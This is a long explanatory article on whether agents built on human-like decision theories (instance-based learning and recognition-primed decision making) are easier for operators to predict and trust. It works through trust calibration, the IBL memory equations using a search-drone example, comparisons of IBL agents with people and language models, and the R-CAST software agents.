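# Do human-like decision processes make autonomous agents easier to predict and trust?

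## What it means to predict an agent and to trust it

An autonomous agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions without step-by-step instruction, such as an autopilot, a warehouse robot or a program that dispatches ambulances. The rule that turns an agent's observations into actions is its policy. Some engineers write the policy as a cognitive model, a program that copies the mental steps people use to decide, as far as psychologists know them. Two theories have guided such models. In instance-based learning (IBL), people choose by recalling past cases, giving more weight to those that are recent, frequent or similar to the current situation. In recognition-primed decision making (RPD), experts recognise a familiar type of situation and take the first action that seems workable. Other engineers train a neural network to map observations to actions without hand-built reasoning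 steps, which produces an end-to-end learned policy. Some researchers expect people to find human-like agents easier to predict, and so to rely on them at the right moments.

An operator is the person who supervises an agent, works beside it or decides whether to rely on it. Suppose an operator is watching over two search drones after a flood. Both find survivors at the same rate, which matters because she would have good reason to rely on a drone that found more, however it chose where to fly. One drone runs on a cognitive model that keeps a record of past searches and flies to the kind of place where similar searches succeeded, giving more weight to recent ones. The other runs on a network that learned its policy end to end in simulated floods. Each time a drone is about to turn, the operator has a few seconds to let it continue or take the controls. Which drone's next turn would she predict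 better?

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) retells a cockpit study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods that shows what can happen when people wrongly predict what an automated system will do. Pilots in a simulator had programmed an approach to one runway, with altitude limits along the way. Air traffic control then switched them to the parallel runway. When they entered the change, the software deleted the altitude limits, and the only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. A human copilot would have known that the limits still applied. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the 14 who did notice could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. The pilots had the wrong mental model (an operator's working idea of how an agent behaves and where it fails).

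### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an operator's belief that an agent will do its task well. Reliance is how she acts on that belief, such as by accepting or overriding the agent's decision. Lee and See make much the same distinction in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on people and automated systems. They call trust an attitude, which rests on beliefs, and apply the term only when a person is uncertain and vulnerable, so an operator with nothing at stake has no need to trust the machine.

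Trust in a system and reliance on it can easily differ. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or trust it moderately but trust herself more. In one study that Lee and See describe, errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they felt sure of themselves, than in an unfamiliar one. Researchers often measure only reliance. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, use it as a stand-in for trust because no definitive measure of trust exists. This is reasonable, but results reported as findings about trust may only show how often people accepted advice.

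Operators can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". This is usually called calibration, which means matching how much an operator trusts or relies on an agent to how well the agent performs in each case.

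An average acceptance rate can hide whether an operator knows when to trust an agent. Suppose an agent is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two operators each accept 80 of its decisions. One accepts at random, while the other has some sense of when the agent fails.

| Operator | Accepted, agent right | Accepted, agent wrong | Rejected, agent right | Rejected, agent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts at random (on average) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
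| Can partly tell | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

Both operators rely on the agent 80 percent of the time, which equals its accuracy, so both would count as perfectly calibrated on a measure that compared only those totals. But the random operator accepts 80 percent of both right and wrong decisions, while the discerning operator accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The random operator lacks resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability.

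If each case offers only two options, overriding a wrong decision always means making the right one. The random operator then ends with 68 correct outcomes (64 plus 4) and the discerning operator with 84 (72 plus 12). The agent alone would have had 80, so the random operator's supervision made the results worse.

Henrique and Santos turn this kind of loss into a formula. Their trust calibration distance is

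$$T = \sum_t R_t^{*} - \sum_t r_t$$

where $R_t^{*}$ is the reward for the best decision in case $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward the team actually earned. With one point for each correct outcome, the distance is 32 for the random operator, 16 for the discerning one, and 20 for somebody who accepts everything. The calculation needs known outcomes, so it works only after the fact, and it contains no information about what anyone believed.

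### What it takes to foresee an action

"Predictable" has two meanings in this literature. Tested predictability is how often people correctly forecast an agent's next action. For example, a researcher stops a drone just before it turns, asks the operator where it will go, and counts the correct answers. Rated predictability is how predictable people say an agent is, usually on a questionnaire at the end of a session.

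An operator could easily give the cognitive drone a high rating and still forecast it badly. Each turn might make sense to her once she had seen it, because explaining a turn afterwards is much easier than predicting it. A high score on a forecasting test can also mislead. If a drone turns north nine times in ten, someone who always answers "north" will score 90 percent without understanding the drone. A forecasting score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from always guessing the most common move.

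### Process, behaviour and surface

"Human-like" is at least as ambiguous, because it can refer to three kinds of resemblance. An agent has process resemblance if it reaches its decisions through steps like a person's, as the drone that draws on similar past searches is supposed to do. It has behavioural resemblance if its choices look like a person's, whatever produces them. Many reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from reward by trial and error, have this kind of resemblance. Gonzalez (2023) points out in *Building Human-Like Artificial Agents* that they can reproduce the outcomes of human decisions and still be poor at explaining how people adapt and learn. Surface resemblance is a human-like voice, face, name or way of writing. A drone that announced "I'd try the school next" in a warm voice would have it under either policy. Lee and See (2004) warned that a computer that talks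 like a conversational partner may lead people to credit it with human characteristics and so expect the wrong things of it.

Process resemblance is the hardest of these to establish. Most researchers check a cognitive model by comparing its choices with people's choices, often averaged over a whole group, which gives evidence about behaviour rather than process. Cleotilde Gonzalez, a cognitive scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who introduced IBL with colleagues in 2003, wants tests of the process as well as the outcome, person by person. She names the theory's accounts of recognition and of learning from feedback as its least developed parts. Her evidence that people combine memories into an expected value as the model does is mainly that the resulting choices match. That is suggestive, but reinforcement-learning systems can sometimes pass the same test. So an agent that contains a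 cognitive model resembles people in process only as far as the psychology behind the model is right.

### The case for human-like agents

Gonzalez calls her programme Cognitive AI. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* (Gonzalez and Malloy, 2026) contrasts it with "machine AI", which gets its performance from large-scale optimisation on data. Her main argument for Cognitive AI is that a system meant to help people must anticipate their mistakes. People learn slowly in changing environments and often keep choosing badly even with full feedback and plenty of time, so a system that assumes they are rational will support them poorly. She notes that machine-learning defences in cybersecurity did better when they used accurate models of human choice than when they assumed rationality.

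That argument concerns agents that forecast people. In an interview with Bittel (2026), in *The Next Generation of AI Won’t Replace Humans*, Gonzalez also described forecasts of people. She said that her group's models start near chance and, in some controlled tasks, reach up to 95 percent agreement with a person's choices after a few dozen decisions. The operator with the two drones needs to forecast what the drones will do. Blaha (2019), in *Cognitive Models as a Computational Correlate of Theory of Mind*, holds that teams of people and machines need both kinds of forecast. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other, because a model could predict its operator almost perfectly even if she couldn't predict the model at all.

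Still, the programme's supporters do expect benefits on the human side. Gonzalez and Malloy write that systems which combine human interpretability with machine scale and precision will enhance trust. Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Cognitive AI*, complain that today's data-driven assistants leave people to carry mental models of both the task and the machine's limitations. An agent that decided as its operator does might lighten that load. For this to work, four things have to be true:

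1. People forecast what others will do partly by consulting their own minds.
2. The agent decides by steps similar to a person's.
3. Similar steps give similar choices.
4. Accurate forecasts lead to well-placed reliance.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) supports the idea that people consult their own minds to predict others. It lists what people need in order to work together: an agreement to do so, actions that each can predict, a willingness to take direction, and common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. The paper notes that people can often work out how a teammate is thinking from how they themselves think, but that this seldom works with machines. A supporter of Cognitive AI might conclude that it fails because machines are unlike us, and that it should work with machines that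 are more like us. The paper does not draw that conclusion, and the altitude example shows a difficulty with it. The pilots went wrong because they expected the software to behave as a colleague would. Consulting one's own mind helps only with an agent that is similar, and an operator can't easily see whether it is.

Similar decision processes don't guarantee similar choices, because choices also depend on what each party has experienced. Research in Gonzalez's own field has found that people who read the odds of a rare event tend to give it too much weight, while people who learn the odds from experience act as if the event were rarer than it is. Suppose the operator's briefing sheet mentions a small risk of collapsing walls near the old mill. She would keep clear of the place. A drone with hundreds of uneventful flights in its memory, deciding as a human would, might fly straight in. A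 person with the drone's history might do the same, and the operator would mispredict both if she expected them to choose as she would.

The evidence that Lee and See review is partly encouraging about whether predicting an agent helps people rely on it appropriately. Small faults with unpredictable results damaged trust more than large constant ones, and people kept using faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand, presumably because they could work around it. But an operator can predict what an agent will do without knowing whether it should. Suppose she accepts a turn whenever she would have made it herself. If the drone makes mistakes where she would, she will predict it very well but, in the terms of the table above, accept most of the wrong decisions along with the right ones. Similar performance doesn't reliably bring similar confidence either. In an experiment that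 Lee and See cite, the automation's performance was based on the participants' own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs, but they still had more confidence in themselves.

*Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation*, a preprint written in reply to Gonzalez and her colleague Hoda Heidari, develops the point about shared mistakes. It argues that if noise and bias are basic features of human thought, a helpful system should compensate for them instead of copying them, and that success should be measured by the team's performance, whatever cognitive theory the design follows. There may be a trade-off between building people's trust and raising the team's performance. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes this tension as an inherent limit of any single model and proposes switching between specialised models to avoid it.

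### The rival view: simple and consistent

On the rival view, people can usually predict a machine because it behaves simply and consistently and they can see what it is doing. Almost everybody can predict a thermostat, for example, though it doesn't think like a person. Klein, Woods and colleagues themselves lean towards this view. They write that people readily hand tasks to "simple deterministic mechanisms whose design is artfully made transparent", but are usually reluctant to trust complex agents to the same degree. They add that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable. This is a particular difficulty for IBL, because an agent that learns from every case, and gives recent cases more weight, may act differently on Thursday than it did on Monday in the same situation.

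The remedies proposed in this research have little to do with the human mind. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say users should be able to see what an agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they need to. Lee and See recommend simpler algorithms and displays of intermediate results, and suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can judge when to rely on it. A designer could give some of these features to an agent with a learned policy, for instance by showing the drone's planned path on the operator's screen before the drone turns.

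Both views imply that a learned policy whose workings stay hidden will be hard to predict, so comparing the two drones would not show which view is right. A third drone might, if it followed one fixed rule, such as flying to the nearest unsearched roof, and found survivors at the same rate as the others. If the operator predicts this drone best, consistency explains more than likeness does. To support likeness, she would have to predict the cognitive drone better than the rule-bound one, preferably in situations new to both her and the drones.

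## How an instance-based learning agent decides

The drone that flies where similar searches have succeeded could be an IBL agent. It would then choose each turn by a short calculation over stored experiences, which anyone with the right numbers could do in advance. Most of the calculation comes from ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational), a theory of human cognition that is also a programming environment. ACT-R includes formulas, which psychologists worked out from experiments, for how easily people recall things. Gonzalez and two colleagues built the first IBL model inside ACT-R and used it to simulate people running a water purification plant under time limits. Later models kept the memory formulas and dropped the rest of ACT-R. The model in *Instance-based Learning* (Lejarraga, Dutt and Gonzalez, 2010) ran in Microsoft Excel.

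### One decision, step by step

An IBL agent stores each experience as an instance, which records a situation, an action and an outcome. The situation is a list of features, such as the depth of the water and the type of building. The outcome is a number, and higher is better. To choose, the agent finds the instances that fit each option and combines their outcomes into a single value for that option.

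It begins by giving every instance an activation, which measures how available the instance is in memory. PyIBL's *Internals*, a chapter in the manual of a Python library from Gonzalez's laboratory, gives the activation of instance $i$ at time $t$ in three parts, which add up to

$$A_i(t) = \ln\Big(\sum_{t' \in \mathcal{T}_i} (t-t')^{-d}\Big) + \mu \sum_{j} \omega_j\,(S_{ij}-1) + \sigma\,\xi_i$$

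The logarithm is larger for experiences that are more recent or more frequent. $\mathcal{T}_i$ is the set of earlier times at which the agent had this experience, so $t-t'$ is the age of each occurrence. The decay $d$ (0.5 by default) sets how fast memories fade. An experience from one step ago has an activation of $\ln 1 = 0$, and one from four steps ago has $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. If the experience occurred at both times, its activation is $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$.

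The middle part covers similarity. $S_{ij}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely feature $j$ of the stored situation matches the present one. $\omega_j$ is that feature's weight, and $\mu$ is the mismatch penalty, which sets how much differences matter overall. A perfect match subtracts nothing. The penalty has no standard value. Unless the modeller sets one, PyIBL leaves the penalty out and counts only instances that match exactly.

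The last part is noise, which stands for the unreliability of human recall. $\xi_i$ is a random draw from a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on zero, and $\sigma$ scales it, with a default of 0.25. The agent draws a new $\xi_i$ for each instance every time it decides.

Next, the agent turns activations into probabilities of retrieval:

$$P_i(t) = \frac{e^{A_i(t)/\tau}}{\sum_{i'} e^{A_{i'}(t)/\tau}}$$

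The sum in the denominator runs over all the instances that fit the option. $\tau$ is the temperature, set by default to $0.25 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.354. At a low temperature the most active instance gets nearly all the probability, and a higher temperature spreads it more evenly across the instances. For example, if one feature of an instance only half matches, with a weight and a penalty of 1, then at the default temperature that instance gets about a quarter of the probability that an exact match of the same age would get.

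Finally, the agent averages the outcomes $u_i$, using those probabilities as weights. This step is called blending, and it gives option $k$ the value

$$V_k(t) = \sum_{i} P_i(t)\,u_i$$

The agent chooses the option with the highest blended value, acts, and stores the result. If the result exactly repeats an earlier experience, the agent adds the current time to that instance's record, which raises its activation. Otherwise it creates a new instance.

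An agent with an empty memory has nothing to blend, so modellers usually give each option an invented first outcome. They tend to set it above anything the task can pay, which makes untried options attractive. Lejarraga and colleagues work through an example in which one button pays $4 or nothing and another always pays $3, but both start with a stored payoff of $30. The agent presses the first button and gets $4. That button's value drops to 8.29 while the other's is still 30, so the agent tries that one next. The invented outcomes fade from memory because neither button ever pays $30.

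### A switch with no new evidence

Suppose the drone can reach a flooded district by two routes. The river route is risky. It gave 10 points one step ago and 0 points four steps ago. The road always gives 7. The situation is the same every time, so the similarity term is zero, and we leave out the noise for now.

The instance with outcome 10 has an activation of 0, and the instance with outcome 0 has an activation of −0.69. Dividing each activation by 0.354 and taking the exponential gives 1 and 0.14, so the retrieval probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The river's blended value is therefore about 8.8. The road's blended value is 7 regardless of how old its instances are, because they all have the same outcome. The drone chooses the river because its blended value is higher.

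Suppose instead that twelve steps pass before the drone has to choose, and it learns nothing new about either route. The two river memories are then 13 and 16 steps old, with activations of −1.28 and −1.39. Their retrieval probabilities are now 0.57 and 0.43, and the river's value is about 5.7. The drone takes the road, although neither route has changed.

This happens because the calculation depends on the ratio of the two memories' ages. At first the bad memory was four times as old as the good one, so the good one had much more weight and the drone's estimate was, in a sense, too optimistic. Twelve steps later the bad memory was only 1.2 times as old. As both memories fade, the river's value falls towards 5, the plain average of its two outcomes.

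| Steps later | Age of the 10 | Age of the 0 | Value of the river | Choice without noise | Chance of taking the river with default noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 8.8 | River | 74% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 7.3 | River | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 6.9 | Road | 49% |
| 12 | 13 | 16 | 5.7 | Road | 37% |

Without noise, the drone switches away from the river permanently at the third step, because only another trip there could raise the river's value. With the default noise, the odds shift away from the river gradually.

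### What an observer would need to know

To foresee the switch, the operator would need the drone's history on both routes, including when each outcome occurred. Someone who started watching after the bad trip would know only about the 10, and might reasonably expect the drone to keep using the river. The operator would also need the drone's noise and decay settings. When Lejarraga and colleagues fitted their model to people's choices, the best-fitting values were a noise of 1.5 and a decay of 5, ten times the default decay. With those values, the drone would switch after six steps instead of three.

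The operator would also have to know what counts as a step. According to PyIBL's *Reference*, time in the library is usually a count of the decisions the agent has made, though a modeller can also move the clock forward by hand. An hour of hovering would leave the drone's memories no older, but after twelve quick decisions in another district it would come back and take the road. The operator's own memory doesn't measure time in decisions, so even if it fades according to the same formula, she can't rely on her own sense of how recent the river trip was.

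Noise limits how accurately anyone could predict the agent's choices. An observer who knew every number in the table and always guessed the likelier route would be right 74 percent of the time at the start and 63 percent twelve steps later. Some versions of the model add another source of chance. In *The Boundaries of Instance-Based Learning Theory for Explaining Decisions from Experience*, Gonzalez describes one that has a fixed probability of repeating its last choice without using its memory.

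One advantage of an IBL agent is that a designer can show the operator the numbers behind its choices. PyIBL can report each option's blended value, along with every outcome that went into it and that outcome's retrieval probability. A display showing the river's blended value at 7.3 and falling would make the switch fairly easy to foresee. But this is the kind of help the rival view recommends, and it would work even if people's memories worked quite differently.

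### How closely IBL agents match people

Gonzalez and her colleagues have mostly tested something else: whether IBL agents choose as people do. These are tests of behavioural resemblance.

The best results come from simple tasks and averages over many people. Lejarraga and colleagues used data from the Technion Prediction Tournament, a contest between models of choice. In each problem, people chose repeatedly between two unlabelled buttons, one with a sure payoff and one with a gamble, and learned the payoffs only by pressing. The team fitted the model's noise and decay to 60 problems, and its rate of risky choices on those problems correlated at 0.91 with people's rate. With the same settings, the model then predicted choices in 60 new problems better than any model that had competed on this type of task. This is a good test because the model had only two adjustable numbers, and neither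 was fitted to the new problems.

In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, Du, Prebot and Gonzalez (2024) had 120 people defend a small simulated network over seven episodes of 25 steps. Each person faced one of two automated attackers: Beeline, which goes straight for its target, or Meander, which quietly tries to take over every machine. The team also ran 40 IBL defenders in each condition for 2,000 episodes. Both people and IBL agents lost more to Beeline at first, and both improved more against it. The study is weaker than its title suggests because it compared average loss curves, whereas in a Turing test a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. That people and agents found the same attacker harder may reflect the attackers more than how the defenders think.

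*Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez, 2023) made a more demanding comparison, in which people and agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid looking for the most valuable of four targets. Each move carried a small penalty, and hitting an obstacle carried a larger one. An episode ended when the player reached a target or had taken 31 steps, and each player had 40 episodes on the same grid. In "simple" grids the best target was one step further away than the nearest alternative, and in "complex" grids it was four steps further.

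The agents were three versions of IBL and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of the reward each move will eventually bring. The IBL versions differed in how they shared out credit for reaching a target. One gave every move in the episode equal credit, another gave later moves more, and a third (IBL-TD) borrowed Q-learning's method of updating its estimates after each move. In the first experiment, 206 people in the two conditions could see the layout of the grid, though not where the targets were. These are the percentages of episodes in which players reached the best target, and in which they reached it by a shortest path:

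| Player | Simple: best target | Simple: shortest path | Complex: best target | Complex: shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71 | 66 | 48 | 43 |
| IBL, equal credit | 80 | 14 | 73 | 37 |
| IBL-TD | 68 | 49 | 62 | 44 |
| Q-learning | 67 | 46 | 61 | 40 |

Q-learning came closer to people than equal-credit IBL on all four of these averages, but Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equal-credit IBL matched human performance best, based on how performance changed over the 40 episodes. In the simple grids, equal-credit IBL found the best target about as often as people did from early on, while Q-learning and IBL-TD started very badly, learned fast and eventually overtook people in the complex grids. The averages don't show these changes, so the conclusion has some support, but the result is much less clear than their summary of it. They also ran the equal-credit agent on standard settings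 and tuned Q-learning to reach the best target as often as possible, so neither agent was set up to imitate people.

The 14 percent in the table is perhaps the most useful number for an operator. If an equal-credit agent happens to reach the best target by a winding path, it credits every move on that path, including the detours, and so repeats them. People tended to set off in a straight line and almost never revisited a square. An operator who expected the agent to move as she would might correctly guess its destination but be wrong about many of its moves.

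People also settled for the nearest target more often than Q-learning did, in 17 percent of complex-grid episodes compared with 6 percent. In a second experiment, 194 people saw only one square at a time, which gave them roughly the same information as the agents. The match became worse in this fairer comparison, as people's success in complex grids fell to 24 percent while the equal-credit agent's was still 73 percent.

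#### Predicting what a particular person will do next

A model can match players' average behavior and still be wrong about most individuals. Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez (2024), in *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions*, therefore had models predict a player's next episode in the grid game from that player's past episodes. They compared IBL with two language models, Mistral 7B and the much larger Llama-3 70B, using data from 206 players who saw the grid and 194 who saw one square at a time. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which target the player would reach.

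| Condition | IBL | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid, simple | 68.8% | 65.8% | 65.1% |
| Whole grid, complex | 56.0% | 59.4% | 52.3% |
| One square, simple | 60.8% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| One square, complex | 38.2% | 60.2% | 54.2% |

IBL beat both language models in the easiest condition but did very badly in the hardest. It was the most accurate over the first ten episodes, when there was little data, and then the language models caught up. Mistral also predicted the paths best in all four conditions. The language models had an advantage because their prompts explained the rules of the game, while IBL had only the players' past moves. But both language models are old by now, and a current one might well do better.

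Two other things make the numbers hard to interpret. The comparison did not include a simple rule such as "the player will return to the same target as last time", which could do well when people play the same grid 40 times. The paper also gives the default settings as a decay of 0.25 and a noise of 0.5, which reverses PyIBL's defaults. This may be a misprint, but if the model ran with those values, it could matter a good deal. In the route example, they would put the river at 6.2 from the start, and the drone would take the road straight away.

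*Analysis of Large Language and Instance-Based Learning Models in Mimicking Human Cyber-Attack* also found mixed results when it compared how well IBL and GPT-4o reproduced the behaviour of 84 people. The participants worked in pairs to attack a simulated network in which half the machines were decoys. The study trained the models on 80 percent of the human data and tested them on the rest. IBL was better at reproducing attacks on decoys, while GPT-4o was better at reproducing attacks on real machines.

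Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez's *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* reports an experiment on IBL agents as teammates. As part of it, 194 people each chose 90 times between two rooms of a burning building. An IBL model with default settings never matched more than 65 percent of their choices, when guessing would match 50 percent. After the team fitted five settings to each person, the match reached 80 percent within the first five of 30 blocks. But the team measured the match on the same choices it had used to fit the settings, so the 80 percent shows how well the model can describe a person's choices and probably overstates how well it would predict them. Both figures are below the 95 percent that Gonzalez mentioned for some controlled tasks.

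Even a close match to human choices reveals little about the process behind them, as language models illustrate. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that language models' average choices look very human in tasks where people learn from experience, although the models learn differently. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) also concludes that language models' decision mechanisms differ from people's. IBL's equations at least start from experiments on memory, which gives some independent reason to think its process is human-like.

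### What the theory leaves to the modeller

The equations define how similarity is used but not what makes two situations similar. A person has to choose the features, their weights and the function that compares them. In one example in PyIBL's manual, the programmer sets the similarity of red and pink to 50 percent and that of every other pair of different colours to zero. If the drone has no feature for wind, it will treat a calm day and a gale as the same situation, which an operator who can see the weather would not expect. Gonzalez notes that experts pick out a few telling features while novices search more widely, so a list that suits one may be wrong for the other.

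Delayed rewards are a separate difficulty. If the drone finds a survivor after thirty turns, the theory doesn't specify which turns deserve credit. In the grid game, giving every step equal credit led to the detours, while using Q-learning's method made the agent's early behavior very unlike people's. Gonzalez cites other work in which IBL agents using Q-learning's method learned much as people do, so the best way to assign credit may depend on the task. PyIBL's manual still labels delayed feedback experimental and warns that careless use can produce biologically implausible models.

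The agent's memory also grows. Activation fades, but the agent keeps every instance and goes back over the relevant ones at each decision. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2021) measured the effect on running time in *SpeedyIBL*. A run of 100 games of Ms. Pac-Man took about 45 hours with PyIBL and under two minutes with their faster library, which does the arithmetic on whole lists of numbers at once. The memory still grows with the faster library, and speed doesn't help the agent generalise. In that game each situation was a full image of the screen, and the agent used only exact matches, so it treated two screens that differed only in the position of one ghost as unrelated. The agent averaged 228 points a game in a maze whose ordinary dots alone are worth 1,740.

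Some researchers now want a neural network to supply the features. *AIBL* (2026) describes each situation by an embedding, a list of typically 64 to 1,536 numbers that a trained network produces, and sorts instances into active, forgotten and surprise memory. The agent still decides by weighing stored experiences, so a designer could show the operator which ones counted. The operator would find it harder to see why the agent treated them as similar, because people usually can't interpret the individual numbers in an embedding.

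## How a recognition-primed agent decides

An IBL agent puts a value on every option and takes the highest. The theory of recognition-primed decision making began with evidence that experts in a hurry often don't compare options at all. In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at a fire. The commanders had 23 years of experience on average. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports that the researchers had expected commanders to narrow the choice to two options and compare those. They considered this hypothesis radical, but it still assumed more comparison than they found.

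Each officer described a difficult incident from start to finish. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline with him and asked about each decision point, meaning a moment when he could have acted differently. Officers usually couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest something a novice might try. The team found 156 decision points and sorted them by how the commander had settled on an action:

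| How the commander chose | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 |

A textbook decision-maker lists the options, scores each on several criteria and picks the one with the highest total. The commanders settled most decision points in under a minute, which leaves little time for that, and they didn't feel that they had been making decisions. Commanders deliberated more at the pumping-station fire, where an oil tank had ruptured, flames rose more than 50 feet and the local commanders had never seen anything like it. They compared options or worked out new ones at 12 of 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 elsewhere. Experts may fall back on deliberation when they recognise nothing, but these commanders also had to decide in groups, which involves more discussion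 anyway.

Commanders thought of one particular past event in only three of the 117 cases. One commander saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Klein and colleagues suggest that the officers had fought so many similar fires that the memories had merged into general types. IBL, by contrast, keeps every experience separate. The officers may have done so too, since they could report only the memories they were aware of.

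Interviews can show only what commanders remember doing. The researchers also had to infer much about the decision points, and they did not formally measure agreement among the people who sorted them. But the interviewers asked first about rules and comparisons, and looked for another account only when an officer reported neither, so any pressure from them should have produced more reports of comparisons. Klein and colleagues present the model as a hypothesis drawn from the interviews. They did not set out to judge whether the decisions were good.

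### Recognition, diagnosis and simulation

Klein's model has three variants. In the simplest, the commander recognises the type of situation and does what usually works. Recognition gives him a typical action, along with the cues that deserve attention, the goals that make sense, and expectations about what will happen next. At a fire in a plastics factory, one commander saw smoke at the front and aimed his hoses at its source. He knew that the smoke should turn whitish within a minute if the water was reaching the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

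In the second variant, the situation is unclear and the commander has to diagnose it. *On Shared Situation Awareness for Supporting Human Decision-Making Teams* (Fan, Sun and Yen, 2005) describes two ways of doing this. He can match what he sees against situations he knows or, if nothing fits, build a story that explains how the situation came about. He may realize that he needs a diagnosis when an expectancy fails. In one house fire, an officer's crew sprayed what looked like the source, but the water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, while Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect did not fit the pattern of a typical fire.

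In the third variant, the commander understands the situation but isn't sure that an action will work, so he imagines carrying it out. One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from a sign support on a highway overpass. He thought of the standard harness, pictured his crew turning her over to fasten it, and rejected it as too dangerous. He then rejected a standard strap because it also fastened from the front. His third idea was to use the strap in a new way, but he couldn't find a simple one. His fourth was a ladder belt, which buckles from behind, and he told his crew to use it.

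All this took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side. But the belt was too big, and she slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better. A person or an agent that takes the first workable action can miss a better one.

### From commanders to software

Xiaocong Fan, John Yen and their colleagues at Pennsylvania State University turned the model into software agents called R-CAST. The commanders had learned to recognise fires over many years, whereas an R-CAST agent starts with experiences that its developers write down after consulting experts. Each experience lists cues, goals, expectancies and an action. The agent also has a knowledge base, which holds the facts it has about the current situation. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2005), in *Extending the Recognition-Primed Decision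 Model to Support Human-Agent Collaboration*, describe a cycle of five steps:

1. The agent picks the set of experiences that covers this type of decision. If it has none, it passes the decision to a teammate that does.
2. It looks for missing cues by sending out a scout or asking teammates, who may be people or other agents. Teammates that know what the decision requires can also send information unasked.
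3. It counts how many cues of each experience are true at the moment and selects the experience with the most.
4. It checks that the action is possible, adds the action's expected effects to the knowledge base, and checks whether the goals then come true. If they don't, it goes back to recognition.
5. While it acts, it watches the expectancies. If a crucial one fails, it reconsiders the whole set of experiences. If a lesser one fails, it looks only at the cues connected with that expectancy and adjusts the rest of the action.

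The matching in step 3 is simpler than memory retrieval in IBL because it has no noise and gives no extra weight to recent or frequent experiences. An observer who knew the stored experiences and the current facts could predict the match exactly, unless experiences tied. Step 4 is a simplified version of mental simulation. The commander on the overpass imagined what would happen to the woman's body, while the agent checks a prewritten list of effects.

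Suppose an agent of this kind leads a supply convoy, with an operator in the second truck. A lorry with an open bonnet blocks the street ahead. The agent has two relevant experiences, "ambush" and "breakdown". The cues for "ambush" are a blocked road, an empty street and a vehicle following the convoy. The cues for "breakdown" are a blocked road and an open bonnet.

| What the agent has learned | Ambush cues | Breakdown cues | What it does |
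|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, open bonnet, empty street | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | Asks the last truck if anyone is following |
| A pickup is following | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | Turns into a side street |
| The pickup has parked and people have come out | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | Stops and waits for the lorry |

Before it turns, the agent checks that the side street is clear and that leaving the main road would meet its goal of protecting the crew. The ambush experience includes the expectancy that the pickup will follow the convoy round the corner. When the pickup parks instead, the agent reconsiders and recognises the situation as a breakdown.

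The operator could easily fail to foresee the turn. She can see the open bonnet, and every cue for a breakdown is present, so she might expect the convoy to wait. The agent chooses "ambush" only because three cues for it are present, compared with two for "breakdown". If the developers had given "breakdown" two more cues, such as a driver at the engine and a warning triangle, and both had been present, the agent would have waited. She would predict the agent better by reading its list of cues than by judging the scene herself.

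Other researchers have built recognition differently. John Sokolowski modelled a military commander's decisions with a system of several software agents. Emma Norling worked in the belief-desire-intention framework, in which programmers spell out an agent's beliefs, goals and plans. According to Fan and colleagues, Norling and her co-workers mainly used reinforcement learning to help agents pick up the subtle cues that separate one situation from another. Shane Mueller's Bayesian version calculates how probable each known type of situation is, given the evidence. An operator would probably find learned cues harder to read than R-CAST's written ones. But a Bayesian agent could show that an ambush was only slightly more likely than a breakdown, which a count of cues can't show.

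### Experiments with command teams

Fan and colleagues first tested R-CAST in a simulated battle. Teams had to identify approaching units, destroy the enemy ones and deliver supplies. Six teams had three people, one for each job. In six others, agents identified units and delivered supplies, while a person and an agent together handled the attacks. When the units moved slowly, both kinds of team destroyed every enemy. At top speed the mission was almost impossible for the human teams, but the teams with agents still destroyed 36 percent of the enemy units. Fan and colleagues treat the differences in enemies destroyed and supplies delivered as clear gains, but only the first was statistically significant (p = 0.211 for supplies).

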